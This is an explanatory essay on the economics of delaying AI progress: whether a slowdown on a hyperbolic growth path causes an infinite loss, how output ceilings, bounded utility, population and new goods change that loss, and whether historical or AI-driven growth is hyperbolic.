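| 19.99 | 2,000 | 20 | 1,980 | 91 |
| 19.999 | 20,000 | 20 | 19,980 | 137 |

The last column gives the total loss to date from the delay, in years of present output. The loss is less than one year's output halfway to the singular date, reaches 13 years' output by year 19, and is more than three times as large five weeks before the singular date.

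At that point, the delayed economy is about 20 times as rich as today's and is itself a year away from infinite output, so the loss is enormous only in comparison with the original path.

The accumulated gap has no upper limit, but it grows much more slowly than the gap at a single date. Whenever the time left before year 20 shrinks by a factor of ten, the gap at a single date grows about tenfold, while the accumulated gap rises by only 46 years of present output. It doesn't reach 1,000 years of present output until about six millionths of a billionth of a second before year 20, when the original economy would be producing more than 10^23 times as much as today. Nearly all of the infinite loss therefore falls in a period too short for anyone to produce or consume anything.

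### When the accumulated gap is infinite

For any value of ε and any delay d, however short, the gap between the original and delayed hyperbolic paths at date t grows without limit as t approaches T. The original path goes to infinity, while the delayed path approaches y0 × (T/d)^(1/ε), which is finite.

The accumulated gap up to the singular date is infinite only if ε is 1 or less. If ε is greater than 1, the accumulated gap is

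y0 × (T × (d/T)^(1 − 1/ε) / (1 − 1/ε) − d)

These are the results for three values of ε, with T still at 20 years and the delay at one year:

| Accumulated gap, in years of present output | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By year 19 | 199 | 13 | 2.7 |
| By year 19.9 | 3,635 | 47 | 5.6 |
| By year 19.99 | 39,603 | 91 | 7.1 |
| By year 20 | infinite | infinite | 7.9 |

It may seem odd that the strongest acceleration gives the smallest loss. The reason is that a higher ε leaves more of the growth until the very end. When output reaches some level y, the time left before the singular date is

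T × (y0/y)^ε

For an economy that has reached 1,000 times its present output, this is almost eight months if ε is 0.5, about a week if ε is 1, and less than 11 minutes if ε is 2. Even at 1,000 times today's rate, an economy would produce in 11 minutes only what today's economy produces in less than eight days.

We can also see this by cutting the area between the two paths into thin horizontal strips, one for each level of output. On a path with a ceiling, every strip is d years long. On a hyperbolic path, the delayed economy doesn't reach the highest levels before year 20, so those strips are shorter and run only from when the original path reaches that level until year 20. There are infinitely many strips, and their total area is finite only if they shorten quickly enough as output rises, which requires ε to be above 1.

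Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates ε at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. This might suggest an infinite loss, but the historical pattern may not hold in the coming decades.

The same reasoning works for curves that aren't exact hyperbolas. Suppose output rises at a speed f(y) that depends only on its level. The time needed to get from y to slightly above y is then proportional to 1/f(y). According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth has a singular date if these times add up to a finite total:

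∫ dy / f(y) is finite

To get accumulated output instead of time, we multiply each step by the output produced during it. A delay therefore causes an infinite loss before the singular date if

∫ y dy / f(y) is infinite

Growth has a singular date in two of the paper's examples, but the accumulated gap is infinite in only one of them. The gap is infinite when f(y) is y × (log y)², but finite when f(y) is e^y, because output then stays so low until just before that date. So even if output would go to infinity at a finite date, a delay does not necessarily cause an infinite loss before then.

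### Why discounting doesn't help

If growth is hyperbolic and ε is 1 or less, the loss is infinite at any discount rate, whereas a high enough rate always makes the loss finite on an exponential path.

The discount factor in year 20 is 67 percent at a discount rate of 2 percent a year, 14 percent at 10 percent, and about two billionths at 100 percent. Earlier years have higher factors, so even at the 100 percent rate the discounted loss is at least about two billionths of the undiscounted loss, and an infinite loss remains infinite.

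Discounting makes the loss finite only if the discount rate eventually exceeds the growth rate. On the path in the example, the growth rate is 5 percent at the start, 100 percent one year before the singular date, and 36,500 percent one day before it, so it eventually exceeds any fixed discount rate. To make the loss finite, people would have to become infinitely impatient as year 20 approached.

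Discounting for a constant risk of extinction doesn't make the loss finite either. If humanity has a 2 percent chance of dying out each year, it still has about a two in three chance of reaching year 20, and two thirds of an infinite expected loss is still infinite.

### After the singular date

So far we have stopped counting at year 20. The delayed economy doesn't reach infinite output until year 21, so to calculate the full cost of the delay, we have to decide what to assume about the year in between.

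The formula for the path cannot predict output after the singular date, because the growth equation describes output only up to that date. For year 21, the formula gives an output of −20 if ε is 1, and 400 and falling if ε is 0.5. If ε is 2, it requires taking the square root of a negative number.

If we also assume that output stays infinite from year 20 onward, the original economy would have infinite output during the next year, while the delayed one would have finite output at every moment. The loss in that year would be infinite whatever the value of ε.

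With ε at 2, the loss from the delay before the singular date is 7.9 years of present output. The total loss is infinite only because of the year after that date, which depends on an assumption we added. With ε at 1 or 0.5, the loss is infinite even without this assumption.

After year 21, both economies have infinite output, and the difference between them is undefined because infinity minus infinity has no fixed value. For example, n, n + 1 and 2n all go to infinity as n grows, but the difference between n and n + 1 stays at 1, while the difference between n and 2n goes to infinity. Saying that the loss ends when the delayed economy catches up requires a further assumption, that two infinitely rich economies are equally rich.

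The general formula for the cost of a shift, (1 − e^(−ρd)) × (V − y0/ρ), fails for the same reason. We derived it by subtracting e^(−ρd) × V from V, which is valid only when V, the discounted value of the original path, is finite. If ε is 1 or less, V is already infinite by year 20, so the infinite cost that the formula gives is not a valid result. If ε is greater than 1, the value up to year 20 is finite, but V also includes later years, for which the path is undefined.

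Ord's argument in the Forethought essay on advancing progress also needs finite totals, so that the part the two paths share cancels out. A delayed hyperbolic path up to year 21 is the original path up to year 20 with an extra year in front. If we match the two worlds stage by stage, the delayed one goes through everything the original does and also gets an extra year at today's level, but if we match them date by date, it falls infinitely far behind. With finite totals, we could calculate the difference once we knew when each future ended. With infinite totals, we can't cancel the shared part, so we can't use arithmetic to choose between the two comparisons.

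### From an infinite gap to an infinite cost

The argument that any delay causes an infinite loss would go roughly like this. AI will make growth hyperbolic, so output will become infinite at a finite date, and a slowdown will move that date later. People will then miss out on an infinite amount of output, so no finite benefit could justify the delay. Supporters of fast progress don't have to argue this way. Barnett, for example, relies on benefits to people alive today, which are finite.

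The argument works only if output follows the curve all the way to the singular date, since a curve that fits only for a while gives a finite loss. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that when growth comes from AI systems that build better AI systems, reaching a singular date requires the rounds of improvement to become shorter without limit. If each round takes at least some minimum time, even an hour, there can be no singular date, however much each round adds. Johansen and Sornette treat singularities as mathematical idealizations that don't occur in reality but signal that a system is about to change in some major way.

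This view also needs output itself to become infinite, not just some measure of AI. In a 1996 mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky argued that computer power would go to infinity four years after computers could do the work of computer researchers. If power doubles every two years of research time, and the researchers run on the computers they improve, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on, for a total of four years. A one-year freeze at the start would make the total five years. But Hanson (1996) replied that "Computer power does not equal smartness", and neither is the same as output. Aghion and colleagues point out that if physical work that AI can't speed up remains essential, even an infinitely intelligent AI might raise output only modestly.

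Some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of the average time an AI system works before making a mistake. When this average becomes infinite, the system has stopped making mistakes. Reaching that point a year later would mean one more year of occasional errors, which is a finite loss.

The argument also assumes that a slowdown changes only when growth happens, and that people keep benefiting from extra output however rich they are. An upper limit on output or well-being would make the loss finite.

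Even if we accept all of this, an infinite cost is a poor guide to how long a delay should be. A delay of an hour and a delay of ten years would both cost an infinite amount, so we can't tell from the totals that the longer one is worse. But the difference in cost between two delays can be finite. In the example with ε at 1, a one-year freeze already causes an infinite loss before year 20, and extending it to ten years adds only another 37 years of present output to the loss over that period.

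Charles Jones (2023) reaches a related conclusion about risk in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In one version of his model, people can adopt an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite but might kill everyone first. If well-being rises without limit as consumption grows, adopting the AI is the best choice at any risk short of certain extinction, even though the model discounts the future. Jones finds this "unappealing" and prefers to assume that well-being has an upper limit.

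This result compares adopting the AI with never adopting it, so it doesn't show that delay is always wrong. A world that waits ten years also ends up with infinite well-being if it survives. On Jones's assumptions without the upper limit, launching today with a 99 percent risk of extinction has infinite expected value, and so does launching in ten years with a 1 percent risk. By this calculation, the two plans are equally good, so it gives no reason to choose the faster plan or the safer one.

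## What makes the hyperbolic loss finite: ceilings and bounded utility

An upper limit on either output or well-being makes the loss from a delay finite, though not necessarily small.

### A hyperbola that stops at a ceiling

Suppose output starts at 1 and follows the 20-year hyperbola until it reaches a ceiling K, where it stays. The physical limits covered earlier make some ceiling very likely, and Growiec and Prettner also consider a literal singularity physically impossible. The formula for growth toward a ceiling applies again, so without discounting, a delay of d years costs d × (K − 1) years of present output.

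These are the losses from a one-year delay, in years of present output:

| Ceiling K | Original path reaches it | Loss by year 20 | Total loss | Total at a 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 weeks before year 20 | 51 | 99 | 67 |
| 10,000 | 17.5 hours before year 20 | 143 | 9,999 | 6,640 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.5 minutes before year 20 | 235 | 999,999 | 664,000 |

With a ceiling on output, the "infinite" loss becomes finite, and its size depends on the ceiling. To claim that a year's delay loses a million years of present output is to claim that output will level off at about a million times today's level. The number ε, which decided whether the loss before the singular date was infinite, no longer affects the undiscounted total. With a ceiling of K = 100, the discounted loss is 67 years, close to the 66 years for the logistic path that also rises from 1 to 100.

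With the two higher ceilings, nearly all of the loss comes after year 20. The original economy is at its ceiling by then, while the delayed one produces only 20 and needs another year to catch up. The ceiling defines the original economy's output during that year, which the hyperbola's formula couldn't.

A ceiling on output makes the loss from a delay finite, but nobody knows how high the ceiling is, so the size of the loss remains unknown. If output levelled off at the equivalent of today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy, a one-year delay would cost about 10^70 years of present output, which is no more useful for deciding on a slowdown than an infinite loss.

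### How much extra consumption is worth

These figures count an extra unit of output the same for rich people as for poor ones. The most common way to let extra consumption matter less as people get richer is constant-relative-risk-aversion utility:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ln c if γ is 1

Here c is consumption per person, and γ (gamma) is the same number as θ in Growiec and Prettner's model. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. If γ is 0, every dollar counts the same, which is the same as adding up output directly.

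The name comes from how people treat gambles. Someone whose γ is 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that would either double their consumption for life or halve it. Someone whose γ is 2 would turn down the toss even if winning multiplied their consumption by a billion, because only infinite consumption would make up for an even chance of losing half.

If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. We can measure the distance to that limit in years of present consumption, counting each dollar at what it is worth to people today. Going from today's consumption to infinite consumption is then worth

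1 / (γ − 1)

years of present consumption for each year it lasts. That comes to one year if γ is 2 and half a year if γ is 3. If γ is 1 or less, there is no upper limit.

### Utility on the hyperbolic path

To apply this to a hyperbola, suppose that the population is constant and consumption rises in line with output. With ε at 1 and γ at 2, utility above its present level is

1 − 1/y(t) = t/20

Output grows to infinity, but utility rises in a straight line and reaches its limit in year 20. A one-year delay costs exactly one year of present consumption. Almost all of this loss, 0.975 years, comes before year 20, and the rest comes while the delayed economy catches up.

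With log utility (γ = 1), the loss before year 20 is about four years of present consumption, even though the loss of output over the same period is infinite. But if consumption stays infinite from year 20 onward, the total loss is infinite, because for a whole year utility is infinite on the original path and finite on the delayed one. The same is true of any γ below 1. If γ is no higher than 1 − ε, the loss is already infinite before year 20.

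With γ above 1, the year after the singular date adds only a finite amount, because even infinite consumption gives finite utility. The table combines both remedies for a one-year delay without discounting, in years of present consumption:

| Ceiling K | Output counted directly | γ = 0.7 | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 9.9 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 49 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
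| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 207 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| None | infinite | infinite | infinite | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Log utility gives an infinite loss only if consumption becomes infinite. With a ceiling of 10^70 times today's consumption per person, a year's delay would cost about 161 years of present consumption. With γ at 2 or 3, the loss hardly depends on where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

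### The 1-to-100 example again

For the earlier logistic path, these are the costs of a one-year delay in years of present consumption:

| | Output counted directly | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 99 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 2% discount rate | 66 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The delay and the growth path are the same in every column, but the discounted cost ranges from 66 years of consumption to about five months. Most of the difference comes from the years when people are already rich. With γ at 2, output doubles by year 9, and the rest of its climb to 100 adds no more utility than that first doubling did. Jones (2025) makes the same point in a set of slides by saying that we don't need a fourth flat-screen TV.

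Bounded utility therefore makes the early part of the transition more important. Most of the harm would come from delaying the first doubling of output. A delay that began after output had risen tenfold would do little harm.

### How much risk Jones would accept

*The A.I. Dilemma* is about the risk of extinction, not delay, but it shows how much depends on γ. To weigh consumption against survival, Jones needs a value for a year of life. US studies put it at around $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

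In the simpler of Jones's two models, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs, with a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 years of consumption (the 10 percent gain divided by the 1 percent risk). As people get richer, they have more to lose, so the value of a year of life rises until it reaches 10 years of consumption.

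With log utility, the value of life rises slowly. Consumption has to grow 55-fold before a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which takes 40 years and exposes people to a 33 percent risk of extinction. With γ at 2, people stop running the AI after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total risk is 4 percent. With γ at 3, they stop after 2.4 years, when the total risk is 2 percent. But if the risk of extinction is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, they should never turn the AI on, even with log utility.

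In the richer model, people choose once whether to adopt AI for good, and any extinction happens immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which adopting AI is still worthwhile:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
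|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even immediate infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10 percent growth does. Better medicine justifies much more. If AI also halves the death rate, people with γ at 3 should accept about a one-in-four risk of an AI catastrophe. Dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same loss to the person who dies, so a lower chance of one can make up for a higher chance of the other. Extra years of life also don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

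One argument for bounded utility doesn't depend on estimates of γ. According to *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Aumann pointed out that if utility had no upper limit, then however small the chance of winning, some prize would be good enough to justify giving up a long and happy life for a gamble between that prize and death. But most people would presumably refuse the gamble if the chance of winning were small enough, whatever the prize.

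### From acceptable risk to the cost of a delay

At the end of the paper, Jones says it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered, but doesn't calculate what waiting would cost.

Suppose we add a one-year delay to the richer model. AI would make consumption infinite immediately, and ordinary growth continues during the delay. The cost of the delay also falls as γ rises, from about 99 years of present consumption if γ is 1.01 to one year if γ is 2 and half a year if γ is 3.

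Mortality is still an exception. If AI would also halve the death rate, the cost of delay with γ at 2 rises from 1.0 to 3.3 years of present consumption. An extra 0.5 percent of people die during the wait, and an upper limit on the value of consumption doesn't make those deaths any less bad. For someone who accepts bounded utility, the strongest argument against a delay is that it postpones medical progress, more than gains in wealth.

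Jones's risk limits themselves don't carry over, because they depend on how much better life is than death. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, Growiec and Prettner would accept a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction under log utility, 0.28 percent with γ at 1.5, and about 0.001 percent with γ at 2. The last figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's. Their numbers imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they would need for life to be barely better than death. With γ at 2, a year of life would then be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, which is hard to believe. This disagreement affects the cost of a delay only if the delay also leads to deaths.

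To compare a delay with the safety it might bring, though, we need a value for being alive. At a 2 percent discount rate, a future in which everyone lives as they do now is worth 6/0.02, or 300 years of present consumption. In the 1-to-100 example with γ at 2, the AI transition adds about 40 years. A delay that costs 0.8 years of present consumption is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.8/340, or 0.24 percentage points.

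| | Output counted directly | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the future, in years of present consumption | 3,630 | 473 | 340 | 321 |
| Cut in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay | 1.8 points | 0.7 points | 0.24 points | 0.13 points |

These figures assume a small initial risk. If the risk is larger, an even smaller reduction is enough, because people have less to gain from launching AI quickly.

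A rougher method gives a similar answer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American. The delay costs 0.8 years of consumption, or about $32,000, so to be worthwhile it would have to lower the risk of death by about a third of a percentage point.

Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds a six-month pause to Jones's simpler model. In this version, AI raises growth to 30 percent, and the pause reduces the yearly risk of running it from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause achieves the larger reduction.

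This is surprising, since waiting costs more when γ is low. But people in this model also choose how long to run the AI. If γ is low, they run it for longer, so they benefit from the lower yearly risk for longer. If γ is high, they switch it off early, and there is less risk for a pause to reduce. The result might be different for AI that nobody can switch off. (Houlden also estimated the best length for a pause, but later found an error in that code.)

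### More people

An upper limit on each person's utility doesn't limit total utility if the number of people can grow. Suppose output rises a hundredfold because there are 100 times as many people, all living as people do today. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a one-year delay costs 99 × 6 = 594 years of present output before discounting, six times the loss if we count output directly.

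The factor of six comes from the United States, and a worldwide estimate is lower. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2023) finds that, on average across countries since 1960, a 1 percent increase in population has added about as much to total well-being as a 3 percent increase in consumption per person. With a factor of three, the loss would be about 300 years of present output.

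Population growth can also change Jones's results. The model keeps the birth rate constant, so halving the death rate makes the population grow faster forever. When Jones lowers the discount rate enough that the far future matters a great deal, the acceptable risk with infinite consumption rises above 90 percent, even with γ at 3. If mortality doesn't improve, the acceptable risk falls to 0.9 percent.

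The objection matters only to people who think it is good to create more happy lives. Someone who cares about average well-being, or only about people who already exist, can ignore those 594 years. Even if we count them, physical limits on the population keep the loss from a delay finite, but its size would again depend mostly on how high those limits are.

### New goods

Even for a constant population, utility might have no upper limit, because growth can bring new products. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists might find that utility approaches a limit as people get more horses, and conclude that growth could never take anyone past it. But a middle-class American today is probably better off than that limit would allow, because of goods that society doesn't have.

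In Trammell's model, the utility from each good has an upper limit, and every new kind of good raises the limit on total utility. People divide their spending evenly among the goods available. If total consumption and the number of goods both double, consumption of each good stays the same and total utility doubles. If the number of goods grows as fast as consumption until the singular date, the loss from a delay becomes infinite again, even when γ is 2.

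This applies only to goods that are really different. A loaf of bread twice the usual size gives people nothing they couldn't get from two ordinary loaves.

There is some evidence that new goods have raised the limit in the past. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) use the extra pay people accept for riskier jobs to estimate how much better American lives have become. This extra pay depends on how good people expect the rest of their lives to be and on how much they value an extra dollar. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to estimate how the value of an extra dollar has changed, which lets them work out the change in lifetime utility. They find that lifetime utility has risen more than fivefold since 1940, while the usual calculation with a fixed utility function gives only about a doubling.

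The result isn't very reliable. In the version based on census estimates of the risk tradeoff, Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility has fallen by 0.5 percent a year since 1980, a period that includes the arrival of the internet and mobile phones. If the correct interest rate is four percentage points above the US Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

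New goods also make output a less useful guide to how much harm a delay would do. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of the *Canterbury Tales*. Anyone can now open as many free digital copies as they like, so the number of copies is in effect already infinite, but this hasn't made anyone infinitely well off. People spend their money on new books instead. They might lose very little if a huge increase in the quantity of existing goods came later, but delaying a new treatment could do great harm even if it barely changed GDP.

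### Choosing γ

If the range of goods and the number of people stay the same, the size of the loss depends mostly on γ. A one-year delay on a hyperbolic path can cost at most 1/(γ − 1) years of present consumption, which is 100 years if γ is 1.01, ten if it is 1.1, two if it is 1.5 and one if it is 2. Raising γ from 1.01 to 1.1 lowers this limit by 90 years, but raising it from 2 to 3 lowers it by only six months.

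Growiec and Prettner test values from 0.7 to 2, a range they say comfortably covers the reasonable estimates. Most estimates for individuals are above 1, but Growiec and Prettner warn that the people who decide whether to deploy AI may be much more willing to take risks than others.

Estimates of γ also depend on which decisions economists study. According to Trammell, people act as if γ is high when they choose between safe and risky investments, but as if it is lower when they decide how much to save for a richer future. The estimate from saving may be too low, because people may save partly in expectation of new things to buy. In Trammell's model, if variety grows half as fast as consumption, someone whose true γ is 3 saves as if it were 1.5. This matters because a lower γ implies a larger loss from delay, and the estimate from saving may seem more relevant since a delay changes when people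 consume.

All of these estimates come from people at today's levels of wealth. Applying them to people a hundred or a million times richer assumes that γ stays constant over the whole range, which nobody has been able to test.

The same γ also has very different consequences for rich and poor people. Jones notes that poorer people should be more willing to risk their lives for a higher standard of living, because extra consumption is worth more to them. They also lose more from a delay. If γ is 2 and AI raises everyone's consumption by the same percentage, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average person loses ten times as much utility from the delay.

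## Whether growth is or could become hyperbolic

Output could follow a hyperbola part of the way, even if it never follows it to the date when the curve goes to infinity. The further it follows the curve, the more a delay costs. The evidence on hyperbolic growth comes from the long history of population and output and, more recently, from AI systems that help build their successors.

### The prediction for November 13, 2026

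In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates. They called their paper *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, after the day on which the curve went to infinity. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, write the curve in a simplified form:

population in millions = 215,000 / (2026.87 − year)

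Here 2026.87 is November 13, 2026 as a decimal. The table compares this curve with the dates that Johansen and Sornette give for each new billion people, and with today's population:

| Year | Hyperbola (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1927 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 1960 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 1974 | 4.1 | 4 |
| 1987 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 1999 | 7.7 | 6 |
| Start of 2026 | 247 | 8.3 |

The curve has only two constants, yet it was still accurate 14 years after von Foerster's group published it. But the date has now passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people, a number the curve reached around the start of 2001.

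On this hyperbola, the yearly growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.8 percent for 1970, 3.7 percent for 2000 and more than 100 percent for this year. By Johansen and Sornette's figures, actual population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1970, slightly above the curve, and then began to fall. It is now below 1 percent. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses the episode to warn against extrapolating from a period of rapid growth. He cites a 2019 UN projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. More recent projections are lower.

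### Why growth sped up for so long

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). A larger population has more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. For most of history, people who learned to produce more food raised more children instead of becoming richer. A larger population therefore improved technology, which let the population grow further. Kremer used population estimates going back a million years and found that the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size, which is the pattern of hyperbolic growth.

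Some of Kremer's evidence doesn't depend on those estimates. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several regions off from one another for roughly ten thousand years. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, the largest connected area, had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania.

Kremer's model can also explain why the hyperbolic trend ended. Once people become rich enough, they choose to have fewer children, so extra output no longer leads to more people who can think of ideas.

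Johansen and Sornette later fitted similar curves to output as well as population, using UN population figures and the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, both running from year 0 to 1998. They estimated the singular date at 2052, give or take ten years, using curves with oscillations that quicken toward that date. A simpler curve for population gave 2078, and they acknowledged that when the date is free to vary, many different curves fit almost equally well. They took the 1970 peak in population growth, about 80 years before their singular date, as a sign that the transition to something new had already begun. That makes their prediction hard to test, because slowing growth doesn't count against it.

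Roodman's model of world output since 10,000 BCE includes random shocks, so it gives a range of dates at which output would become infinite, with a median of 2047. Bellina and colleagues find that world output since the year 700 has risen with the inverse square of the time left before such a date. That corresponds to a feedback strength, ε, of 0.5, close to Roodman's 0.55.

### Problems with the historical record

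Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the figures for ancient times are too unreliable to show the shape of growth. Estimates of world population in the year 1, for example, range from about 170 million to 400 million, and the simplified hyperbola gives only 106 million. The early output figures are even less reliable. DeLong estimated them partly from population, so it isn't surprising that Johansen and Sornette found the same singular date for both.

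Garfinkel also pointed out that a few separate growth spurts can look like one smooth curve when viewed over a long period. Hanson had earlier described history as a series of periods of exponential growth. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years once they farmed. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. We can calculate when growth should speed up next if a hyperbola is the right description, but if growth comes in spurts, we can infer from the earlier ones only that another is possible, not when it will happen.

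Hyperbolas also turn up where they probably mean very little. Bellina and colleagues discuss two lists of milestones in the history of the universe and of life, such as the origin of the Milky Way, the Cambrian explosion and the emergence of democracy. The pace of events follows a hyperbola in both lists, with singular dates of 2029 and 2027. But people who draw up such lists know more about recent events and may care more about them, which alone would make history seem to accelerate.

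Modern output figures are much better, and they don't fit a hyperbola. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, world output grew by almost 5 percent a year from 1950 to 1973. It has grown by about 3 percent a year since then and is now about five times as large as in 1973. If growth were hyperbolic with ε at 0.55, that fivefold increase would have raised the growth rate from 5 to about 12 percent. Bellina and colleagues find a similar pattern earlier in US patents, which grew very rapidly until about 1860 and exponentially after that.

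### How AI could restore the feedback

Population stopped driving growth in this way because extra output no longer led to more people. AI might take over that role, since a company with more money can run more copies of an AI researcher. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes hyperbolic growth as having returned as a hypothesis about software.

Ord sets out the basic model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research effort. Then

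yearly increase in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help, and is usually below 1 because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The number β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the power on A is 1 − β. That is less than one, so growth slows down. But if AI does the research, L is the available computing power multiplied by A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers. The power on A then becomes

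1 + λ − β

Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, and ε is the difference between them. In that case, ideas still get harder to find, but the number of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

For example, suppose that efficiency is doubling every year when AI takes over the research, that computing power stays constant, and that λ is 0.7:

| β | Power on A | Time to a thousandfold gain | Singular date |
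|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.4 years | 7.2 years |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 7.2 years | 14.4 years |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 10.0 years | none |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14.4 years | none |

A small difference in β determines whether the model reaches infinity at a finite date, but it has much less effect on how long a thousandfold gain takes.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this model to several research sectors that help one another. Better software can speed up research on chips, for example, and better chips can speed up research on software. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns. This condition is easier to meet than the one in the basic model because no single sector has to meet it alone.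 In a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI, automating all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

Nobody knows whether the real economy meets this condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves measuring it to future research. It is also uncertain whether λ would stay the same with billions of AI researchers. The usual models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because it requires that research can always be split into more useful tasks that can be done at the same time. A billion researchers can't finish a month-long experiment in a day. The article still predicts that automated research will lead to a technological explosion,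 but perhaps a later one.

### Why the length of each round matters

In these equations, every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a lab has to design, train and test a new model before the model can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it matters more for a singularity than how much each cycle adds.

We can see the difference by changing the 20-year hyperbola from the earlier sections so that each year's output affects growth only in the following year. Output starts at 1 in both columns:

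| Year | Continuous feedback | Yearly feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 19 | 20 | 7.1 |
| 20 | infinite | 9.6 |
| 25 | no value | 2,073 |
| 26 | no value | about 217,000 |

With yearly feedback, output still grows faster than any exponential and is enormous by year 26, but both output and the loss from a one-year delay are finite at every date. By year 20, the loss is 8.6 years of present output instead of infinite, and by year 25 it is more than 2,000 years. The wait for feedback therefore only postpones the very large losses, unless something else slows growth.

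For there to be a singular date, the time each round of growth takes has to shrink toward zero quickly enough. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singular date. If each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's example, even adding the same amount in every round reaches infinity in a finite time. Bellina and colleagues find the same problem in their models of population and technology, where the singularity appears only when they replace separate steps with continuous time.

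Ord doubts that the generation time can get anywhere near zero. An AI system might rewrite its own scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools, in seconds, but those improvements would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

On this view, the most plausible path begins with exponential growth at the speed of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI takes over more of the research and shortens each round, and only this stage would look like a hyperbola. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, which levels off at a ceiling.

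Accelerating growth doesn't prove that a measure will become infinite by some date. Ord gives the example of a measure that rises by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would outgrow every exponential but never become infinite. Measurements over a limited period can't settle whether such a date will come, since growth could always slow down or speed up later.

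### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that rapid growth in AI could last long enough to produce systems far more intelligent than people. He argues that such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

One is that research gets harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research in today's money produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. The models above already include this effect as β. Thorstad's disagreement with them is about whether the growing number of AI researchers could outweigh it, and for how long.

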